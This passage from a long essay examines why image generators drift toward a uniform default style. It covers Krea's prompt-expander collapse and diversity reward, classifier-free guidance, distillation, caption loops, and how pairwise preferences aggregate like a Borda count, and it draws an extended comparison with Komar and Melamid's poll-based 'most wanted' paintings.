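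Expanders trained this way can settle on a single safe, high-scoring style, especially when the picture scores dominate. Krea countered this with a diversity reward based on DINOv3 embeddings. Each group of expansions for one prompt earned a higher reward if the resulting pictures had different embeddings. The team tried reducing the reward's weight during training, but variety quickly disappeared once the weight became too small, so they kept the reward active to the end.

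A simple model shows why the collapse can be so sudden. Suppose the expander can write prompts in two styles, and the popular style earns $\delta$ more than the other. Let $p$ be the share of expansions in the popular style, $d$ the distance between pictures in different styles, and $\lambda$ the weight of the diversity reward. Two expansions differ in style with probability $2p(1-p)$, so apart from a constant the average reward is

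$$J(p) = \delta p + 2\lambda d\,p(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{4\lambda d}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, the popular style takes these shares:

| Diversity weight $\lambda$ | Share of the popular style |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.25 or less | 100% |

When the weight is below $\delta/(2d)$, the best policy is to always use the popular style. The effect of a KL penalty fades more gradually, because the penalty always leaves the other style some probability. The model also explains why early variety doesn't last. Once the weight falls below the threshold, further training removes that variety, however much the expander had before.

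Krea gives no figures for the collapse or the recovery, but it had little commercial reason to invent the problem. The case is useful because the component that collapsed writes text for the image generator and doesn't make pictures itself. Its text had become uniform, so an outsider who saw the same style from every short prompt might wrongly blame the generator.

Research outside Krea confirms that rewriting prompts can greatly change how varied the images are. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) tested three generators on 50 captions, with ten pictures for each. Prompts from a method called coordinated rewriting produced an average Vendi score, a measure of variety, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of a possible 10. The paper's own method, which draws on a list of several hundred visual attributes, raised the average to about 6.7.

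### Signs of sameness in Krea 2

Lee's talk includes a slide of pictures for the prompt "burning skull" as evidence that Krea 2 is more varied than its competitors. Krea 2's four skulls differ from one another, while the four from ChatGPT are orange and similarly composed. Krea chose the prompt and the pictures, so the slide illustrates the company's goal but is weak evidence that Krea 2 achieves it.

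An independent developer, F16, found much less variety in Krea 2 Turbo. Krea released Krea 2 Raw, which it describes as a diverse base for further training, and Turbo, a faster version that needs only eight denoising steps. Turbo was made by distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower one. In *Krea 2 Turbo — SDA Diversity LoRA*, F16 ran ten prompts with 16 seeds each. Turbo drew almost the same tabby-and-white cat 16 times for "a cat sitting on a windowsill", and used the same studio framing for every picture of a woman.

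F16 trained a small add-on to make Turbo respond to changes in the starting noise more as Raw does. The add-on is active only in the first two steps, when the composition takes shape. It raised the average CLIP distance between pictures made from the same prompt by 85%, while HPSv2.1 stayed at 0.299, so by that score at least, Turbo's sameness wasn't improving quality. Training also used CLIP features, which favours the CLIP measure, but the average pixel-level distance rose too, by 39%. F16 warns that the add-on may make anatomical mistakes more likely.

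F16 attributes the lost variety to distillation but published no diversity scores for Raw. Krea also recommends Raw as a starting point for post-training, so Raw and the distilled version may differ in preference tuning as well as in speed. Measuring diversity before reinforcement learning, after it, and after distillation would separate the effects of preference tuning and distillation. F16's example code also sends short prompts to the generator without using Krea's prompt expander, so people who use the full service may see more variety.

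Cloudflare's product page *Krea 2 Large* describes Krea's larger model as having "softer post-training" and rawer, more textured outputs. This fits the idea that post-training adds polish, but a product description is weak evidence, and the outputs may also differ because the model is more than twice the size of the medium one.

Krea describes its next model, Krea 3, as a model for fast, inexpensive editing. An editing model starts from a picture that the user supplies, which already determines much of the style. Running a short text prompt many times would therefore not be a fair way to compare Krea 3 with Krea 2.

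### Classifier-free guidance

Excessive colour in a model with no preference tuning needs another explanation, and the best candidate is classifier-free guidance. Almost every diffusion model can use this technique to follow prompts more closely. At each step, the network predicts the finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, here in simpler notation:

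$$\tilde y = f(\varnothing) + s\,\big(f(c) - f(\varnothing)\big)$$

$f(c)$ is the prediction with prompt $c$, $f(\varnothing)$ is the prediction without it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the result is $f(c)$, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.5 for some area without the prompt and 0.7 with it. At $s = 5$, the guided prediction is $0.5 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.5$, far above the maximum brightness of 1. Real generators mostly work with compressed pictures, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests how guidance can lead to harsh, oversaturated colour.

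Guidance also reduces variety. Roughly, it replaces the distribution of pictures for a prompt, $p(y \mid c)$, with

$$\tilde p(y \mid c) \propto p(y \mid c)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}\right)^{s-1}$$

The ratio in brackets is large for pictures that are much more common with this prompt than in general. Suppose it is 1,000 for a dog facing the camera and 500 for a dog half hidden behind a fence. At $s = 5$, guidance multiplies the frequency of the first kind of picture relative to the second by $2^4 = 16$. The formula matches the KL optimum, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and $s - 1$ in place of $1/\beta$. Guidance therefore works like preference tuning that rewards pictures typical of the prompt, although the match is inexact because guidance acts separately at each noise level.

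Several studies support both effects. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, link the oversaturation to information that builds up in the low frequencies, the broad areas of colour and brightness. Reducing the weight of this information made the colours more natural in several versions of Stable Diffusion and in SiT-XL, a research model trained on labelled photographs with no preference tuning. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that methods for restoring diversity at high guidance still give oversaturated pictures.

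The timing of guidance affects which kind of variety is lost. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts that strong early guidance reduces overall variety and strong late guidance reduces variety in details. In its futuristic city example, concentrating guidance in the late steps produced nearly identical flying cars. The average squared difference between pictures was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under constant guidance.

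*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) measured the effect in distillation by training a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 on targets made at different guidance scales. Everything else stayed the same, and the model generated the test pictures without guidance.

| Guidance scale of the targets | DINO diversity | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
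| 1 | 0.313 | 22.32 | 5.617 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 22.43 | 5.619 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 22.47 | 5.621 |

Diversity fell by 8%, while PickScore rose slightly and the aesthetic score hardly changed. The guidance affected only the targets for the first part of denoising, so its effect would probably be larger if it were applied throughout.

Krea's experience suggests that guidance and preference rewards have similar effects. Krea ran its reinforcement learning without guidance, and the unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones. A developer who then turns on guidance may apply some of the same sharpening twice.

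But guidance can't explain all of the default look. The early FLUX version that Krea started from had already learned to imitate guided output, yet Krea described it as diverse and free of the AI look. Guidance also doesn't explain changes during preference tuning if researchers use the same guidance scale before and after tuning.

### Filtering, synthetic pictures and missing captions

Krea's account makes it plausible that data filtering and synthetic pictures cause the default look, but it doesn't show how much either contributes. The company changed both at once, along with the architecture, the captions and the post-training. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical small models, adding AI-generated pictures to one model's training data and oversampling pictures with high aesthetic scores in another's. Krea ran experiments of this kind on parts of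 the network, such as its attention layers, but reports none for the choices meant to protect style.

FLUX.1 Krea also complicates the case against synthetic data, because Krea fine-tuned it partly on pictures from Krea 1 and still regarded the result as free of the AI look. If generated pictures pass on the style of the model that made them, the result depends on which model is used to make them. Krea used this transfer of style deliberately in 2025 and tried to keep it out of pretraining for its next model.

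Curated fine-tuning can create a house style even without an aesthetic score. If a developer fine-tunes on a few hundred thousand pictures with soft window light, the generator learns to produce that light by default. Krea used curated pictures to reduce an unwanted look, so the same technique can replace one default look with another.

In the talk, Lee also identifies incomplete captions as a cause, one that gets less attention. The program that captioned Krea's pictures described what a painting showed but often didn't mention the white wall it was hanging on, so the generator tended to put a white wall behind any painting a user asked for. This default didn't come from people's preferences or from aesthetic scores. When Krea couldn't correct the captions, it removed such pictures or used fewer of them. Blurred backgrounds could become a default in the same way if captions of portraits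 rarely mention them, though Lee doesn't make that claim.

### Loops of pictures and captions

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs*, found that images can converge without an aesthetic reward. In their setup, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, the vision-language model LLaVA described it, and the description became the next prompt. Across 700 runs of 100 rounds each, the pictures drifted from varied starting points towards about a dozen stock motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

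Each round loses information because the caption leaves out part of the picture and the generator fills the gap with something typical. If 90% of the original details survived each round, fewer than one in 30,000 would remain after 100 rounds. Even a weak tendency towards the typical can therefore dominate after many rounds.

The experiment shows that convergence doesn't require a score for beauty. It is much weaker evidence about the pictures people get from a single prompt, because ordinary users don't pass a picture through 100 captions. Taste could still have influenced the results without a reward in the loop, since people's choices about which pictures to publish, collect and keep shaped what the generator had learned. The loops also converged on a dozen motifs rather than one polished style. They mainly measure which subjects recur, while preference tuning can change the finish of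 every subject.

A closer test would run the same loops with a generator before and after preference tuning. If the tuned version reached the stock motifs in fewer rounds, or reached fewer of them, the difference would be due to the score.

### One model with many tastes

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers another way out of the choice between one company's taste and everyone's average. With its personalization feature, users choose between pairs of pictures, and the service adjusts later pictures to suit their choices. In terms of the formula for the optimum, each user $u$ gets a separate reward $r_u$:

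$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The fashion photographer and the minimalist from Krea's example could then use the same service without either having to accept the other's taste. The formula is only a way to think about the feature, since Midjourney hasn't published how it works.

Personalization deals with averaging over people, but not with the sharpening of small differences. At a low $\beta$, each user would get their own narrow style, and a hundred pictures for the photographer might look as alike as before. One profile also can't represent a person who wants a clean product photograph in the morning and a rough poster in the afternoon.

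Krea 2 instead lets users set the style for each picture. They can supply one or more reference images, mix their styles and adjust the strength of each. A separate control sets how much the pictures in a batch vary. This takes more effort than using a profile, because users have to know roughly what they want or find an example of it. Someone who types a short prompt without a reference image still gets whatever style the expander and the generator produce.

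## Art made to opinion polls and the arithmetic of average taste

Krea attributes part of the default look to pooled taste. In a tuned generator, the effect of pooling is mixed with errors in the score and the sharpening effect of optimization. In the 1990s, Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two artists who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to New York, pooled taste without a learned score or any training. They polled people about what they liked in a painting and then painted the most popular answers.

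### America's most wanted painting

The Nation Institute paid for the first poll, in late 1993. Komar and Melamid, in *United States*, state that the firm Marttila & Kiley surveyed 1,001 adults. These are some of the answers in the *List of USA Survey Results*:

| Subject of the question | Most popular answer | Next most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | Blue, 44% | Green, 12% |
| Setting | Outdoors, 88% | Indoors, 5% |
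| Outdoor scene | Lakes, rivers and oceans, 49% | Forests, 19% |
| Style | Traditional, 64% | Modern, 25% |
| Realism | Like a photograph, 60% | Different-looking, 30% |
| Animals | Wild, 51% | Domestic, 27% |
| Contents | As simple as possible, 71% | Busy, 17% |
| Surface | Visible brush-strokes, 53% | Smooth, 35% |
| Shades | Vibrant, 36% | Paler, 32% |

*Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste* (Dissanayake, 1998) describes the resulting painting, *America's Most Wanted*. It shows George Washington, some children, two deer and a yawning hippopotamus in a blue landscape with water and distant hills. The least wanted painting was an abstract arrangement of hard-edged shapes in gold, orange, peach and teal.

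The artists combined popular ingredients into a picture that goes against one of the poll's clearest answers, since 71% of people wanted a simple one. Few respondents can have wanted the whole combination. If the answers were independent, only about 3% of people would have given the most popular answer on colour, outdoor scene, style, realism, animals and contents. The real figure is probably higher, because people who like traditional art presumably tend to like realism too, but the poll results don't show which answers went together. An aesthetic reward model learns from whole pictures, so it at least has a chance of learning that the hippopotamus doesn't belong next to Washington.

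Polls in nine more countries, from Iceland to Kenya, led to similar landscapes. The project later grew to include the 14 countries and internet poll listed in Dia Center for the Arts' *The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web*. Blue was also the most popular color among the 3,001 people in the *Web Survey Results*, though only 27% chose it.

The paintings make the world's tastes look more alike than the poll answers do. ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book*, a review of the book about the project, reports that the artists used an ideal landscape based on the Italian painter Domenichino as their template. Pictures painted from one template will look similar even if the polls differ somewhat, and these polls did differ. According to *China's Most Wanted*, a summary of the Chinese poll, most respondents there preferred Chinese to Western paintings and thought art should serve a higher goal. In the United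 States, 75% thought a painting could just be something a person likes to look at. Gill's *Artist Web Projects Spotlight* mentions two larger exceptions: the French preferred nudes to clothed figures, and the Dutch preferred abstract art.

Many people took the project as a joke at the public's expense. Gill thinks they misread the artists, who wanted new ideas for art and had hoped for more varied answers. Komar seems to have had mixed feelings, since he also hoped the paintings would horrify people enough to change their taste. To illustrate the problem with averages, Komar asked a statistics professor at a public discussion whether, if he ate a chicken and Melamid ate none, the statistics would show that each had eaten half. The professor replied that his method dealt with chicken consumption in general, not with individual eating habits.

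### Calendars or savannahs

The philosopher and critic Arthur Danto used calendars to explain why so many countries got a landscape, in an essay on the project called "Can it be the Most Wanted Painting even if nobody Wants it?" *Aesthetic Universals* (Dutton, 2005) summarizes his argument. Kenyans preferred something like a nineteenth-century American landscape to any recognizably African style, and according to the poll they also tended to have calendars at home. On this view, people learn their taste from mass-produced pictures.

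Denis Dutton, also a philosopher, replied that this does not explain why calendars show such landscapes. In *The promised land*, Dutton (2009) argues that people inherit the preference from ancestors who lived on African savannahs, where a liking for water, scattered trees and open views helped them survive. His main experimental evidence is a study by the psychologists J. D. Balling and J. H. Falk, who showed people photographs of five kinds of landscape. Eight-year-olds, none of whom had been to a savannah, liked savannahs more than any older group did.

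That result matches the polls poorly. In the experiment, people aged 15 and over liked two kinds of forest as much as savannah, and the American poll surveyed adults. The experiment's photographs also contained no water or animals, while water was the most popular outdoor subject in the American poll, far ahead of forests (19%) and fields and rural scenes (18%). The poll is decent evidence that Americans like pictures of water. The open, savannah-like layout of the paintings may have come mostly from Domenichino.

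Prospect's *Can evolution explain aesthetics?* (2009) adds that liking a kind of land is different from liking pictures of it, and that cultures have long exchanged pictures. The Dutch result, which Dutton's book does not mention, is awkward for him too, as The American Scholar's review, *The Peacock Problem*, notes. But one exception doesn't refute a tendency, and calendars could strengthen a preference that people already had. The Kenyan poll might help decide between the two explanations if its individual answers survive. If Kenyans without calendars wanted the same landscape as those with them, Danto's explanation would look weaker.

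### A song for 72% of listeners

Komar and Melamid then turned to music with the composer Dave Soldier, who wrote a new poll. About 500 visitors to Dia's website answered it in spring 1996. *The People's Choice Music* contains two songs based on the results. The most wanted one is a love song of about five minutes for a medium-sized band, in a rock and R&B style, with moderate tempo and pitch range. Soldier predicts in his notes that 72% of listeners, plus or minus 12%, will like it "unavoidably and uncontrollably".

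The most unwanted song lasts over 25 minutes. It has bagpipes, an accordion, an operatic soprano who raps, and a children's choir singing holiday songs and jingles. Soldier calculates that fewer than 200 people in the world would enjoy it.

The notes are playful but explicit about two assumptions that matter for average taste. For the most wanted song, Soldier assumes that preferences for each quality follow a bell curve, which has one peak, so the middle is also the most popular choice. But if half of listeners want slow music and half want fast, the middle may be nobody's favourite.

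For the unwanted song, he assumes that dislikes are unrelated, so that someone who hates bagpipes is no more likely than anyone else to hate elevator music. If 25 features each put off half of all listeners, one person in $2^{25}$, or about 33.5 million, would tolerate them all. That is about 175 of the 5.9 billion people alive in 1997. But likes and dislikes tend to go together. If just one person in a thousand enjoys musical provocation of every kind, the song has an audience of nearly 6 million. Averaging people's answers one feature at a time can't reveal such a group, however large the poll.

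### Two groups and three pictures

A small example shows what pooling does when tastes come in groups. Suppose a generator can make three pictures, A, B and C, for one prompt. Everyone rates them honestly from 1 to 10, and there are only two kinds of people:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 40% of people | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean rating | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

A developer who goes by mean ratings will choose B, a compromise that is nobody's favourite. One who asks people to compare two pictures at a time will choose A, the majority's favourite, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40 even though 40% of people rate it 1. If the generator had data on which group each user belonged to, it could give every user a picture they would rate 9.

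The bland compromise that Krea complains of fits the first method, but most developers now use the second, which relies on pairwise choices. The more natural worry there is that the majority gets what it wants and the minority gets nothing.

### What pairwise choices add up to

The second method is a little more complicated than a majority vote, because developers fit a single score to all the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, this score ranks options by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Dividing its points by the number of ballots times the number of rivals gives its average win rate.

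The result follows from the Bradley-Terry model in a few lines. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all raters who choose $a$ over $b$, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. The scores $r$ fit best where the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which means that for every option $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$. The left side increases with the score of $a$, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

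In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and C wins 40%. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. Tuning turns these small gaps into large differences in how often each picture is made. If the reference model makes the three pictures equally often, a model tuned with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ makes A about 93% of the time. The majority's average rating is then 8.8 and the minority's is 1.3.

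Oddly, the winner of a Borda count can depend on options nobody wants. If we add a dull picture, D, that both groups rate 3, all raters prefer B to D, but only 60% prefer A to D, because the minority dislikes A even more.

| Average win rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 60% | 50% | 40% | |
| With D | 60% | 67% | 40% | 33% |

The compromise now gets the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed and A still beats it 60 to 40. So a preference score depends partly on which failures its dataset contains. Comparisons with mediocre pictures that everyone finds tolerable favour safe compromises, while comparisons among strong, distinctive pictures favour the majority's favourite. A developer who replaces old generators' output with new generators' output may unintentionally change which of the two scores higher.

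Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide distribution can show that people disagree about an output, as the variance of the votes did for AVA's photographs. A developer could use this to see that A and C are divisive, but the distribution alone doesn't show which user wants which.

### How much taste people share

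How much pooling loses depends on how closely real people resemble the two groups. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 faces for attractiveness. They separated the taste raters shared from private taste, which differs from person to person. Private taste made up 75% of the two combined for abstract art and 40% for faces.

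These shares set a limit on what an average can do. Suppose a person's opinion of a picture is a shared part plus a private part that is unrelated to it. Then even a perfectly measured average has a correlation with that person's opinions of only

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \text{private share}}$$

which is 0.5 for the abstract art and about 0.77 for the faces. If both parts also follow bell curves, the average correctly predicts which of two random pictures a person prefers with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. That comes to 67% for abstract art and 78% for faces. More raters and better models can't improve on this, because the remaining disagreement is real. (The limits would be somewhat higher if part of the private share is just that some people give higher ratings to everything.)

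Other studies find a similar order. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports that when Vessel and Rubin had people choose between two real-world scenes or two abstract images, each person chose consistently, but people agreed much more about the real-world scenes. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* describes high agreement on faces and natural landscapes and much less on abstract images. Landscapes are among the things people agree about most, which may help explain why Komar and Melamid's polls converged.

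Taste in sound seems to vary widely from person to person. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used recordings of 22 trained singers performing the same melodies in the style of a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and found that listeners differed greatly in which voices they liked. A single enjoyment score for songs with vocals may therefore be a poor predictor of how much an individual listener will enjoy them.

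Average taste is not necessarily a good guide for prompts that ask for a face or a landscape. Vessel and Rubin think people agree about real-world scenes because the subjects mean similar things to them. Most people would presumably choose a beach over a car park. But in preference tuning every candidate for a beach prompt is a beach, just as every candidate for "wolf" was a wolf under the LAION score, so the candidates differ mostly in style and execution. People probably do agree that a beach with melted palm trees is worse, but they may agree much less about whether it should look like a snapshot or an oil painting. Nobody seems to have measured the private share for pictures that differ only in style, which is the figure that matters for preference tuning.

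### The television in the showroom

The example so far assumes that people's choices show what they want. The blogger thesephist came to doubt this after generating a few hundred images with Midjourney v6 and with DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model without preference tuning. Midjourney's pictures were more detailed and realistic, but DALL-E 2's had more surprising colours and interpretations of the prompt. The post compares preference data to a wall of televisions in a shop, all set to their brightest and most vivid colours. A normal screen looks dull next to a bright one, so the bright one sells, even if its turquoise oceans look wrong at home. Recorded music had a similar "loudness war", in which producers tried to make each track louder than its neighbours.

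Comparing pictures in pairs has two separate problems. People who judge at a first glance may favour qualities they would later tire of. And even if they judged each picture perfectly, preferring one picture would not mean wanting every picture to resemble it. For example, somebody may like a waterfall better with a rainbow and still not want a rainbow over every waterfall.

Some invented numbers make the second problem concrete. Let $q$ be the share of waterfall pictures with a rainbow. A picture with a rainbow is worth 1 to a viewer who hasn't seen one before, and a picture without is worth 0.8. Each kind loses up to half a point as it becomes more common. The average value is

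$$U(q) = q\,(1 - 0.5q) + (1-q)\big(0.8 - 0.5(1-q)\big) = 0.3 + 1.2q - q^2$$

The rainbow always wins a single fresh comparison, so tuning pushes $q$ towards 1, where the average value is 0.5. The best mix has rainbows in 60% of the pictures and an average value of 0.66. Personalization wouldn't help here, because everyone has the same taste.

The idea that repetition lowers value has some support. Dutton's *Aesthetic Universals* cites the psychologist Colin Martindale, who attributes stylistic change in art to people tiring of what they have seen too often. The blog post supports its claim about first glances only with informal comparisons, and the two generators also differ in training data and design.

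Several questions in the American poll asked about pictures for the home, and the answers were nothing like the generators' default look. More people wanted paler or darker shades (54% together) than vibrant ones (36%), most wanted a simple picture, and most preferred visible brush-strokes to a smooth surface. Generators tuned on side-by-side choices have tended towards vivid colour, elaborate detail and smooth finish. The showroom argument predicts this difference, but the comparison is loose because the two groups answered some thirty years apart and people don't always choose what they say they prefer. A proper test would have people choose between pairs of pictures, hang both on their walls for a month each, and then choose again.

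### Average taste as a default

Average taste makes most sense as a default for prompts that leave the style open, such as "a dog". In the two-group example, B earns an average rating of 6.0, which no other choice beats. If the generator instead makes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time without knowing who is asking, the average rating falls to about 5.2, because many people get the wrong picture. A developer who simply restores lost variety could therefore make people like the typical single picture less.

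This argument is sound only under conditions that often don't hold. One condition is the right kind of average. Ranking by mean rating favors the compromise, but a score fitted to pairwise choices can favor A, even though 40% of users rate it 1. Developers who defend preference tuning as the safe option are often using pairwise choices, while their argument applies to mean ratings.

The argument also depends on the user getting only one picture. Variety lowers the average rating in that case, but can raise it when the user chooses from several. Suppose a service shows four pictures, each equally likely to be A or C, and the user keeps the best. Only one set in 16 lacks the user's favourite, so the picture kept has an average rating of 8.5, compared with 6 if all four were B.

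For a default to suit its users, the raters also have to resemble them. A default based on pooled answers from all the countries Komar and Melamid polled would give the Dutch a landscape, although the Dutch poll favoured abstract art.

Most importantly, users can say what they want. At public meetings, Komar and Melamid asked people what they would commission from their favourite artist if money were no object. Seemel (2026) quotes some of the replies in *Komar and Melamid’s Handmade Version of AI-generated Art* and remarks that they read like image-generator prompts. One person wanted a portrait with the grandchildren in hockey gear, the wife by Modigliani and the children by Ben Shahn. Another wanted an "Abstract of scared cats". These selected replies don't show how varied the public's wishes are overall, but the poll's multiple-choice questions could not have produced them.
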